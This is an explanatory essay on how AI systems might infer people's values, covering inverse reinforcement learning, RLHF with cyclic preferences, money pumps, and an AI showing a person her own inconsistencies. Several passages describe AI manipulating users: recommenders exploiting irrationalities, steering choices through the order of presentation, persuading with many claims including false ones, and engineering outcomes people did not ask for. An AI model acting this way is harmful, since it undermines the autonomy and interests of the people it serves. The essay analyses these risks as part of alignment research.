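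Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or just liked one branch better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation. People and the program agreed fairly well, but one path fit several accounts of what the walker wanted.

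In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour to reach it. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that ignored temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the 50 people, 27 (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that people generally infer a preference for the less frequent choice in such cases. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a better standard than agreement with human observers.

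### Why behaviour does not reveal its own errors

The program could recognise Alice's temptation because its designers had told it to look for temptation. An AI would be more useful if it could work out for itself how a person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

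They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. If R is the reward, p the planner and π her behaviour in every situation, then p(R) = π. The AI knows π and has to find p and R, but any reward fits π if it is paired with a suitable planner. These three pairs, for example, all predict exactly what Ana does.

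| Planner | Reward | How an AI would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing what she does |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do anything else |
| Indifferent: acts as she does whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Nothing would help or harm her |

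Watching her for longer can't rule any of them out, since they agree about every situation she could ever be in.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

- One short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns any fitting pair into Ana's behaviour. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than a description of her behaviour.
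- A few more short instructions turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
- Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. The right reward and its exact opposite therefore come in about equally simple pairs.
- The right pair is probably more complicated than the pairs in the table, because it has to record how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants.

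They offer the last step as a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgments about bias contain a lot of detail that behaviour doesn't determine. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair had a one-letter name.

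Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would need assumptions to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. If her reasoning were a computer program, we could tell which by reading a variable named "probability of winning", provided that the variable really stood for that. Nothing in a brain has such a label, so someone has to interpret it. We could also watch her play when she knew Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

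### The assumptions that make inference possible

To rule out the absurd possibility that Ana always does the opposite of what she wants, a designer has to assume something about her that her behaviour doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them because they often agree about what others want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that idealising a person's preferences should involve removing her unconscious prejudices.

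Assumptions like these are at least partly value judgments. Facts can settle whether the shouting man is angry, but not whether his anger is bad. In the smoker's case, one designer might assume that people want what they regularly choose, and another that they want what they endorse when calm. Both designers can predict every cigarette she smokes, but they disagree about whether an assistant would help her by buying more. A neuroscientist might discover that her cravings and her plans to quit come from different parts of her brain, but someone would still have to decide which the assistant should serve.

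Treating the cravings as errors assumes that she has a truer set of wants underneath, which revives the dispute about an inner rational agent. Armstrong's synthesis plan uses her meta-preferences to supply some of the missing assumptions, but a designer still has to decide how much authority to give those meta-preferences.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person can depart from the designer's assumed model before the AI learns the wrong reward. They suppose that the AI has unlimited data and that the person does have a reward function.

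If the AI assumes that people always choose the best action, it can learn the wrong reward when that assumption is even slightly wrong. The noisy-choice model is much more tolerant. If Ana might take any available action, and takes the best one most often in every situation, the AI will learn a reward under which the right actions are best, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. This condition covers someone who occasionally misses her bus, but not someone who smokes on nine days out of ten against her own values, or a version of Alice who usually goes in whenever she reaches a doughnut shop.

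An AI sometimes also has to rank the actions that fall short of the best. The noisy-choice model can then still give the right ranking only if any mistake in it is about β, which measures how reliably the person chooses.

None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose Ana gives up one unit of pleasure today to practise for a concert in ten years. If a benefit loses 10 per cent of its value with each year of delay, the concert must be worth at least 2.9 units to her. If it loses 1 per cent a year, 1.1 units is enough. The AI can't tell from her practising which discount rate is right, and Skalse and Abate point out that researchers usually pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

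These results are about learning a reward that gives exactly the right answers. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct answers, and suggest measuring the distance between two rewards instead of just checking whether they are equivalent. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), takes this approach.

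### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

One could try to reduce these errors by giving the AI a detailed model of how people go wrong. Gorman and Armstrong think this is dangerous, because such a model also shows how to exploit people. They simulate a system that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000, and is rewarded only if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree and five that play on her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances between the video and the user on these two sets of features, she finishes it with probability

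exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

She benefits only from a match with her preferences. Gorman and Armstrong set the benefit at 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 is the value of what she would otherwise have done with her time.

A system with full information about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos, and left them worse off by about 2.4 points a day. A system that always picked the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3 points. Among the systems built to get videos watched, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that started with information only about their irrationalities did the most. As they learned, all of these systems became more like the one with full information.

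Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm came from systems whose goal was to get videos watched, and the simulation's designers assumed that cliffhangers have no value to the user. An assistant that knew about Alice's weakness for doughnuts could suggest Beth's route, though the same information would help a doughnut company decide where to open its next shop. Learning values directly also requires normative assumptions, so it does not avoid the problem of choosing them.

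An AI that can influence the behaviour it learns from poses a further risk. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that assigns a small probability to people really wanting whatever they pursue after it has manipulated them. It could gain by getting them to pursue something very easy to supply.

### What preference training does with a cycle

Skalse and Abate's results don't apply to someone with cyclic preferences, because no reward function could be right for her. Developers nevertheless often fit a reward function to people's choices without checking for cycles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, the noisy-choice formula for two options. It gives each option x one score, r(x),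 and takes the probability that a person prefers x to y to be 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

Suppose one of Ana's three idealised selves, picked at random each time, answers the AI's questions. The answers then follow the selves' majority cycle, favouring post over orchestra, orchestra over parents and parents over post, each by two to one. If the AI asks about each pair equally often, every option wins half its comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts a probability of one half for every comparison.

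Developers measure the error of such a model by its average loss, where the loss on each answer is −ln(q) and q is the probability the model gave to that answer. Equal scores give a loss of −ln(1/2), or 0.693. A model that knew the true probabilities would do better:

−(2/3)ln(2/3) − (1/3)ln(1/3) = 0.637.

Someone who had no opinion and tossed a coin for each answer would also get equal scores and a loss of 0.693, but no model could predict her answers any better. The developer can therefore distinguish Ana's conflict from a lack of opinion only by trying a model that can represent a cycle.

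Equal scores at least don't favour any of the three lives. But suppose the AI happens to ask about the post and the orchestra four times as often as about each of the other pairs. The model ranks the post first, staying near her parents second and the orchestra last, although none of the selves has changed her mind. It also predicts that Ana will prefer the post to staying near her parents 56 per cent of the time, when she does so only a third of the time.

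*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second component to the model so that it can represent cycles. The first component gives each response an ordinary score, and the second gives it a position, like rock, paper or scissors, that affects which responses it beats. In Ana's case with equal numbers of questions, the scores would be equal and the positions would explain the whole pattern. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved on Bradley–Terry consistently but modestly, by 1.23 per cent in one case. Huang and colleagues highlight its performance where several answers are about equally good, so part of the benefit may come from handling near-ties better, and the improvement doesn't show how common cycles are.

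In standard training, the AI learns to raise its score from the reward model without moving too far from its original behaviour, so if the options score equally, it keeps recommending whatever it recommended before. Other methods look for an equilibrium instead of using a single score. They treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick an option, and the player whose option Ana prefers wins. The AI looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. For Ana's three options, the only such strategy is to choose each one a third of the time. If the AI always picked the research post, an opponent could pick staying near her parents and win two times in three.

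This is a lottery, with the same drawback as the lotteries that her selves might bargain for. It also gives too little weight to compromises such as the part-time research post in her parents' town. All her selves prefer that post to an equal lottery over the other three options, but it loses to the full-time post by two to one, ties with the orchestra and beats staying near her parents by two to one. In equilibrium, the AI would choose it at most a third of the time, and possibly never, because the game depends only on which options each self prefers, not on how strongly.

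A cycle matters less if some other option beats everything in it, since the equilibrium method would then choose that option every time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this for groups of people who compare responses. If no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle, but there can also be a cycle among the losing responses when one response does beat all the others. For example, a cycle among three bad jobs wouldn't matter to Ana if all her selves preferred a fourth.

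### How often feedback contains cycles

Recent measurements mostly come from language models that judge responses in place of people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2 per cent for GPT-4o on Nectar, a set of AI responses. On questions that need long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. By comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

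A low average rate of inconsistency can hide much higher rates in particular cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four language models compared summaries of the same documents. Between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triples of summaries were cyclic, depending on the model, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For one document, a model's choices were cyclic in 30 per cent of triples, more than the 25 per cent expected from tossing coins.

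We can't tell from these figures how often people's preferences are cyclic, and comparable figures for human feedback are much harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use their memories of a user, shows how unreliable human feedback can be. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of the 75 repeated comparisons.

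Random mistakes alone could make consistent people's answers cyclic. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking and reports each comparison correctly with the same probability, q. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68 per cent if q is 0.8. By a rough calculation, 16 per cent of triples would then be cyclic even though nobody had cyclic preferences. That is higher than any of the average rates for language models, so counting cycles in data collected by asking each question once can't show whether people's preferences are cyclic. Asking the same people each question several times could, because random mistakes would tend to cancel out, whereas the two-to-one majorities among Ana's selves would persist.

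Developers often remove this evidence before training. The memory study tested its models only on comparisons where people had called one response much better, because people's milder preferences were too inconsistent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and describes a process for preparing feedback data. If a cycle conflicts with a reward model checked against reliable human judgments, the process corrects the comparisons responsible or gives them less weight. This is sensible when the cycle comes from careless labelling. If it came from a conflict like Ana's, the process would erase all sign of that conflict.

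### Learning from reasons as well as choices

An AI might do better if people explained their choices. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that talks with each user about examples of an AI's behaviour. After the user comments on a few examples, a language model guesses what she is paying attention to and suggests other things she might consider, and she replies. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of, and uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

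In the first study, 21 people decided whether a simulated agent picking apples on a grid was behaving respectfully. After the conversation, they each labelled 50 scenarios. The second study asked nine people what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas. Blair and colleagues compared their system with a similar one that collected comments but left out the reflective conversation. They also compared it with small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person.

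| | Apple picking | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for apple picking are balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50 per cent.)

The reflective exchange helped in both studies, by 9 and 12 percentage points, although the second result is uncertain because so few people took part. The system needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It did best on the question of what counts as respect, where people disagreed most. On driverless cars, where they agreed more, simple networks trained on more labels did much better than the system. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer system might narrow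 that gap.

But the conversation may have changed the values it was supposed to reveal. Several participants said that the system's suggestions or examples had altered their idea of respect, and they labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. The study therefore shows that a reflective conversation helps to predict what someone will say afterwards, but it does not show whether she would have reached the same view in another way.

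*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that an AI could also use what it knows about some of a person's values to infer others. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but very few have had the chance to show it. We can still tell they would because scorpions threaten other things they care about, such as their health. An ordinary utility function records how much someone values each outcome but not why, so an AI that relies on one can't make this inference.

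In the proposal, an outcome's value to a person is its worth to her for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. An AI that saw her get the injection and wrongly assumed that she liked being vaccinated would keep offering her vaccines even if they didn't work.

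This structure makes part of idealisation easier. If Miriam's vaccine turns out to be useless, the AI can correct the probability and work out that the vaccine's value to her falls to 0, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do for the man with the bleach. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless, but leaves open whether an AI should make such corrections.

The proposal helps less when someone's basic values conflict. It can trace the value Ana places on rehearsal time to music, and the value she places on a house near her parents to family, but it has no further value from which to derive how much music and family should each count. It also gives every outcome a single number, which rules out cycles and gaps in a person's preferences from the start. Finally, it assumes that people value things roughly in line with what those things lead to. The AI therefore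 still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it has to decide when a mismatch between a person's values is a mistake.

### Hidden preferences and missing ones

When an AI can't determine what Ana would want on reflection, her behaviour may conceal a definite idealised preference, or she may not have one. The smoker may have a concealed preference. If every careful route of reflection would lead her to want to quit, there is a right answer, and the noisy-choice model gets it wrong because it treats her habit as her goal. Ana's choice between research and music is different, because her idealised selves would disagree even if the AI understood each of them perfectly.

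Much of the technical work assumes that a person has true preferences to find. Skalse and Abate start from a true reward function, and a better model of the person's biases would bring their AI closer to it. But if the person has no coherent ranking, a better model can't find one. It may even make things worse, because a more accurate account of each of the person's selves would make a designer more confident in a combined ranking that still depended on arbitrary weights.

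People can also answer questions without having a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe evidence going back to the 1960s that many people give different answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled view. They argue that some human feedback also comes from people with no settled view, and that some consists of opinions people form on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

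Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's answers stay the same over time and across different wordings, and whether they predict what she does. These are good tests of her present preferences, but they don't show what she would want after reflection. The smoker might give one answer at breakfast and another after dinner, though all her idealised selves want her to quit. Ana might say "research" every time because her family has always expected it, though her idealised selves are divided.

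Varying the assumptions is a more relevant test than varying the questions. A designer could infer Ana's values using several reasonable accounts of her biases and several reasonable routes of reflection, then check which conclusions stay the same. If all of them imply that she would refuse the worse contract, the AI can rely on that. If the choice between research and music changes with the account or the route, more of the same data won't settle it. The designer might still find a good reason to reject some of the accounts, and so discover that Ana had a preference after all. Until then, an AI that said she preferred research would be reporting its designer's assumptions as her values.

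## What follows if an AI shows that a person's values are inconsistent

An AI that finds a conflict in Ana's values could show it to her and let her decide what to change, instead of settling it with its own assumptions. That seems more respectful than choosing for her, and philosophers have long pointed out such conflicts to one another. But Ana can't work out which of her values to give up just from learning that they conflict, and the way the AI presents the conflict may determine her choice.

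### Finding a contradiction

The AI would collect judgments that a person endorses, look for a set that is inconsistent, and show it to her. Carlsmith gives an example in a later essay on why people should try to make their ethics systematic. Many people think it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. They can also find no morally significant difference between the two cases, so they have to give up at least one of these judgments.

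Human philosophers find sets of conflicting judgments by ingenuity. An AI that had recorded a thousand of someone's judgments could check all of the roughly 166 million sets of three, and it would be surprising if none contained a conflict.

Some of the conflicts would be strict contradictions. Carlsmith's example is someone who intends always to give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to her friends. She can't decide to live with this inconsistency, because she can't act on both intentions. When a friend and a stranger both need her, she will either favour the friend or not.

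Cyclic preferences, by contrast, contradict each other only if the person also accepts that preferences should be transitive. Suppose Ana has compared each pair of options and now agrees with the majority of her idealised selves. She prefers the research post (A) to the orchestra (B), the orchestra to staying near her parents (C), and staying near her parents to the research post. She could act on each preference whenever she had only two options, and could still choose one when she had all three.

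The AI should also check that the cycle is real. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we treat the cowardly stay and the ordinary one as different outcomes, the cycle disappears. Ana might similarly see staying near her parents as loyal when she could have gone to the laboratory, and as timid when she could have joined the orchestra. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise people could explain away any cycle.

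### A case from population ethics

Philosophers have already shown this kind of inconsistency in population ethics, which compares worlds with different people or different numbers of people. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. Scott Alexander retells it in *Book Review* (2022), a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, using a scale on which 100 is the happiest possible life and 0 is a life that someone wouldn't mind losing.

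| World | People | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 billion | 100 |
| Q | The same 5 billion, and 5 billion more | 100 for the first group, 80 for the second |
| R | 10 billion | 95 |

Q seems better than P, because it adds 5 billion people with very good lives and makes nobody worse off. R seems better than Q, because it has the same number of people, more equality and a higher average. If "better than" is transitive, R is also better than P. Repeating the two steps leads to 20 billion people at 90, 40 billion at 85, and eventually a world, Z, with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the claim that such a world is better than P the Repugnant Conclusion. (Alexander ends with a trillion people at 0.01. Each step is supposed to raise total happiness, so Z would actually need more than 50 trillion.)

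Someone who thinks P is better than Z now holds four conflicting judgments. She approves of adding happy people without making anyone worse off, and of making a population more equal while raising its average wellbeing. She accepts transitivity, and she prefers P to Z. The argument proves that she must give up at least one of these judgments, but it doesn't show which.

People have chosen differently. MacAskill accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and he and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that implying it is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander would rather reject the first judgment, and suggests that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. Others would rather give up transitivity.

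Repairing one conflict can create another. Suppose someone decides that adding people is good only if it raises average happiness. Alexander imagines a hell containing 5 billion people with a happiness of −100. Adding 5 billion more at −90 would raise the average to −95, but it would obviously be bad. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on certain short lists, although each condition looks very plausible. An AI could therefore keep finding conflicts after every repair, and the person might never reach a set of judgments she was happy with.

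### The cyclic money pump

Ana might reply that she doesn't mind having cyclic preferences. The traditional answer is that they will cost her money, as in the simplest form of the money pump. Suppose she has the research post and will pay a trader $1 for any option she prefers to the one she has. She pays $1 to stay near her parents instead, $1 to swap that for the orchestra, and $1 to swap the orchestra for the research post. She is back where she started with $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

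*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a similar story, set in 1955. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the gain in prestige outweighs a small loss of salary. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays a lot more. His dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he is back on his original contract and has lost $60.

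Someone who knows which offers are coming can avoid this kind of trap. Ana can see that if she accepted the second offer and took the orchestra place, she would then pay to swap it for the research post and end up there with $3 less. She would rather stop after the first trade, having paid $1 to live near her parents. She prefers this to the research post, so she has no reason to regret the trade.

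The trader can exploit her despite her foresight by changing his offers. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, he first asks for $1 to let her keep the research post and leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the orchestra for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to let her live near her parents, also for free, and then make no more offers.

Ana works backwards from the last offer, where she would choose to live near her parents because she prefers this to the research post. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to living near her parents, so she would accept it and join the orchestra, which she prefers. This means that if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up in the orchestra. She would rather have the research post and be $1 poorer, so she pays, although she could have kept the post for nothing by refusing every offer.

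Philosophers already knew of a money pump that worked on people with foresight. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that the usual reasoning relies on an implausible assumption that the person will go on trusting her own future rationality even after she has made an irrational choice. Their Upfront Money Pump avoids this assumption because every choice that is rational under this reasoning would end the trading.

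Ana could still escape by resolving to refuse all offers and sticking to her plan. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came, she would be choosing the research post while preferring, all things considered, to live near her parents. If she instead stuck to the plan by changing her preferences, she would have abandoned the cycle, which is what the argument said rationality required. Carlsmith doesn't accept that keeping a commitment is irrational when one's preferences have turned against it.

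Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument doesn't give an AI advisor enough reason to disturb Ana's preferences for her own benefit. He says it isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm. He assumes that whether someone is rational can't depend on the situations she faces, so his argument applies whether or not Ana will ever meet such a trader. But her chance of meeting one matters a great deal when an AI is deciding whether to intervene. The AI could protect her with less interference by noticing when a series of trades was leading her back to what she started with.

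People writing about AI often make the broader claim that theorems prove any agent without a utility function will pursue plans that are worse by its own standards. Elliott Thornley has criticised this claim. The theorems people usually cite establish that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a utility function. They don't establish that someone who violates an axiom will lose anything, which requires a further argument such as a money pump. Sami Petersen's rule about options already given up prevents such losses when preferences are merely incomplete. Thornley's criticism therefore mainly helps defend preferences with gaps, and Ana's cycle still needs a defence.

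### Whether a loss is a reason to change

A more basic objection is that an incoherent person has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose someone thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. She will sell an apple for $1, buy it back for $2 and think both trades fair, though she is now $1 poorer. She would think it equally fair to do the reverse and gain $1. Since she values $1 and $2 the same as an apple, it seems that she must value them the same as each other. Her indifference also extends to other goods, since a loaf of bread worth $2 is worth both one apple and two. If she is indifferent between all these things, she doesn't consider herself worse off without the dollar, so losing it can't give her a reason to become coherent.

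This objection goes too far. Her indifference between $1 and $2 follows from her preferences about the apple only if indifference is transitive, and a person with incoherent preferences may not accept that it is. If asked directly, she would presumably say that $2 is better than $1. Similarly, Ana would rather have the research post than the same post and $3 less. She therefore has some reason to regret going round the cycle, which supports Gustafsson's assumption that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free.

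But the objection is right that Ana's preference for keeping her $3 can't show that any of her other preferences is mistaken. It is one preference among several, and she also preferred each life she paid for to the one she gave up.

Carlsmith similarly complains that people who rely on money pumps talk as if becoming coherent meant giving nothing up. Ana prefers living near her parents to the research post, the orchestra to living near her parents, and the post to the orchestra, so whichever she settles on, she goes against one of these preferences. She may care more about any of them than about losing a few dollars. Telling her that rationality is about winning doesn't help, because what counts as winning depends on the values she is thinking of changing.

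Carlsmith thinks there are stronger arguments for transitivity than literal money pumps. One uses lotteries, and we can adapt it to Ana. Suppose she can choose either of two tickets, and a die roll decides what each gives her.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Research post | Orchestra | Near her parents |
| Ticket Y | Orchestra | Near her parents | Research post |

Whatever the die shows, ticket X gives her a life that she prefers to the one ticket Y gives her, so she seems to have an excellent reason to choose X. But each ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of each life, so she also seems to have no reason to care which she gets. Her cyclic preferences make it hard for her to evaluate even a simple gamble, with no trader exploiting her. That is a better reason to want to get rid of them than the loss of $3, but it doesn't show which preference she should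 give up.

### How the presenter can choose the outcome

If Ana decides to break the cycle by reversing one preference, the one she picks determines the life she will lead.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking | Life she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Research post over orchestra | Orchestra, near her parents, research post | Orchestra |
| Orchestra over living near her parents | Near her parents, research post, orchestra | Near her parents |
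| Living near her parents over research post | Research post, orchestra, near her parents | Research post |

An AI can lead Ana to any of these results without telling her anything false. If she compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the AI can choose the result by choosing which option to show last. May's cyclical student would likewise have married whichever candidate he met last.

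To steer Ana towards the research post at the laboratory, the AI first asks her to choose between the orchestra and living near her parents. She picks the orchestra, and the AI then reminds her that she prefers the research post. It can steer her towards either of the other lives by leaving that option out of the first choice and raising it afterwards. All its reminders are true, and Ana would confirm them.

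The same trick works with arguments. If four judgments conflict, any three of them can serve as premises in a valid argument against the fourth. MacAskill argues from premises about adding happy people, equality and transitivity to the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who instead rejects that conclusion, and keeps the premises about equality and transitivity, can prove just as rigorously that adding happy people is not always an improvement. A person who hears only one of the four arguments may think that logic has settled the question, but she is much less likely to think so after hearing all four.

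Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* describes a helper who can't avoid steering the person they help. A man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year he wants to survive until the next. The helper, who manages his diary, has to introduce him to one of two philosophers. One will persuade him to follow his long-term preference, and the other his short-term ones. Whichever he meets first will convince him permanently. The helper is trying to serve the man's preferences, but has to choose what they will be. Idealised preferences can also be path-dependent, but in this case someone else chooses the path.

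Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that most plans for aligning AI with people neglect this kind of difficulty. They ask whether a person is aligned with herself, in the same sense that an AI can be aligned with a person. In their simple model, a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into actions. "What she wants" could mean the result of that process, what the parts want, or what the parts would agree on if the process were better.

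An AI can go wrong whether it serves a person's request as it stands or serves the conflicting parts of the person. If someone asks an AI to make her more productive at work, one that serves the request as it stands might stop her caring about her friends, family and hobbies. If she asks for a holiday for her and her partner, an AI that serves her parts might simulate years of her inner debates, conclude that she would rather leave him, and book somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that if designers have no explicit idea of how their AI handles such conflicts, the result "can be pretty much anything".

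They don't think meta-preferences will solve the problem either, because a person could probably bring her preferences and meta-preferences into balance in many ways. The AI could show Ana her cycle and leave the final decision to her, but if it chooses what to show her first, its presentation becomes part of how her conflicting wishes are turned into a decision.

### How persuasive an AI can be

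An AI's influence over Ana also depends on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

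The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

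The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive, but the restriction changed other things too, so the drop in claims may not be why the AI lost its advantage.

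The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Ana may therefore be unable to tell whether her AI is being accurate. Even accuracy wouldn't be enough to protect her, because an AI could give her thirty true reasons to become a researcher and only three to become a musician.

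Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about opinions that people can revise, but less so about Ana's job, because she has to answer the university by Friday and it will have hired someone else long before the effect wears off.

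These experiments are limited evidence about Ana. The participants were paid, they were talking to strangers, and nobody showed them contradictions in their own values. People may also hold more firmly to their feelings about their parents than to their views on public policy. But the AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, and Ana doesn't yet know much about life in a laboratory.

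### Ways to respond

If the AI presents the cycle fairly, Ana could revise one of her judgments, preferably for a reason other than the contradiction. If she had just been to a wonderful concert when she compared the orchestra with living near her parents, she might compare them again on an ordinary day. Finding that the concert had swayed her would count against that judgment in particular, whereas the cycle counts equally against all three.

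She could also admit that she has no settled view about some of the pairs. If she wants to keep transitivity, withdrawing a single judgment isn't enough. Suppose she stops ranking her parents against the research post but still prefers the post to the orchestra and the orchestra to her parents. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the post to her parents, so she has to withdraw a second judgment to leave that question open. If she keeps only her preference for the post over the orchestra, the AI can rule out the orchestra and leave the other two lives unranked. This would be a good response if she had given her original answers only because the AI kept asking.

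A more radical response is to reject transitivity. Carlsmith imagines a conversation with someone who would rather do this than accept the Repugnant Conclusion. She plans to choose one option from everything available and stick with it, and she estimates that her occasional unforeseen losses would be very small. Carlsmith replies that she may behave oddly if she doesn't know what options are coming. She might choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla, learn that strawberry is also on the menu, and pay to switch to vanilla, but she thinks she can live with this.

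Ana might tolerate the inconsistency too, since she will choose between these three lives only once. It would be a bigger problem for an AI that made hundreds of decisions for her, because the order in which it considered the options could determine all of them.

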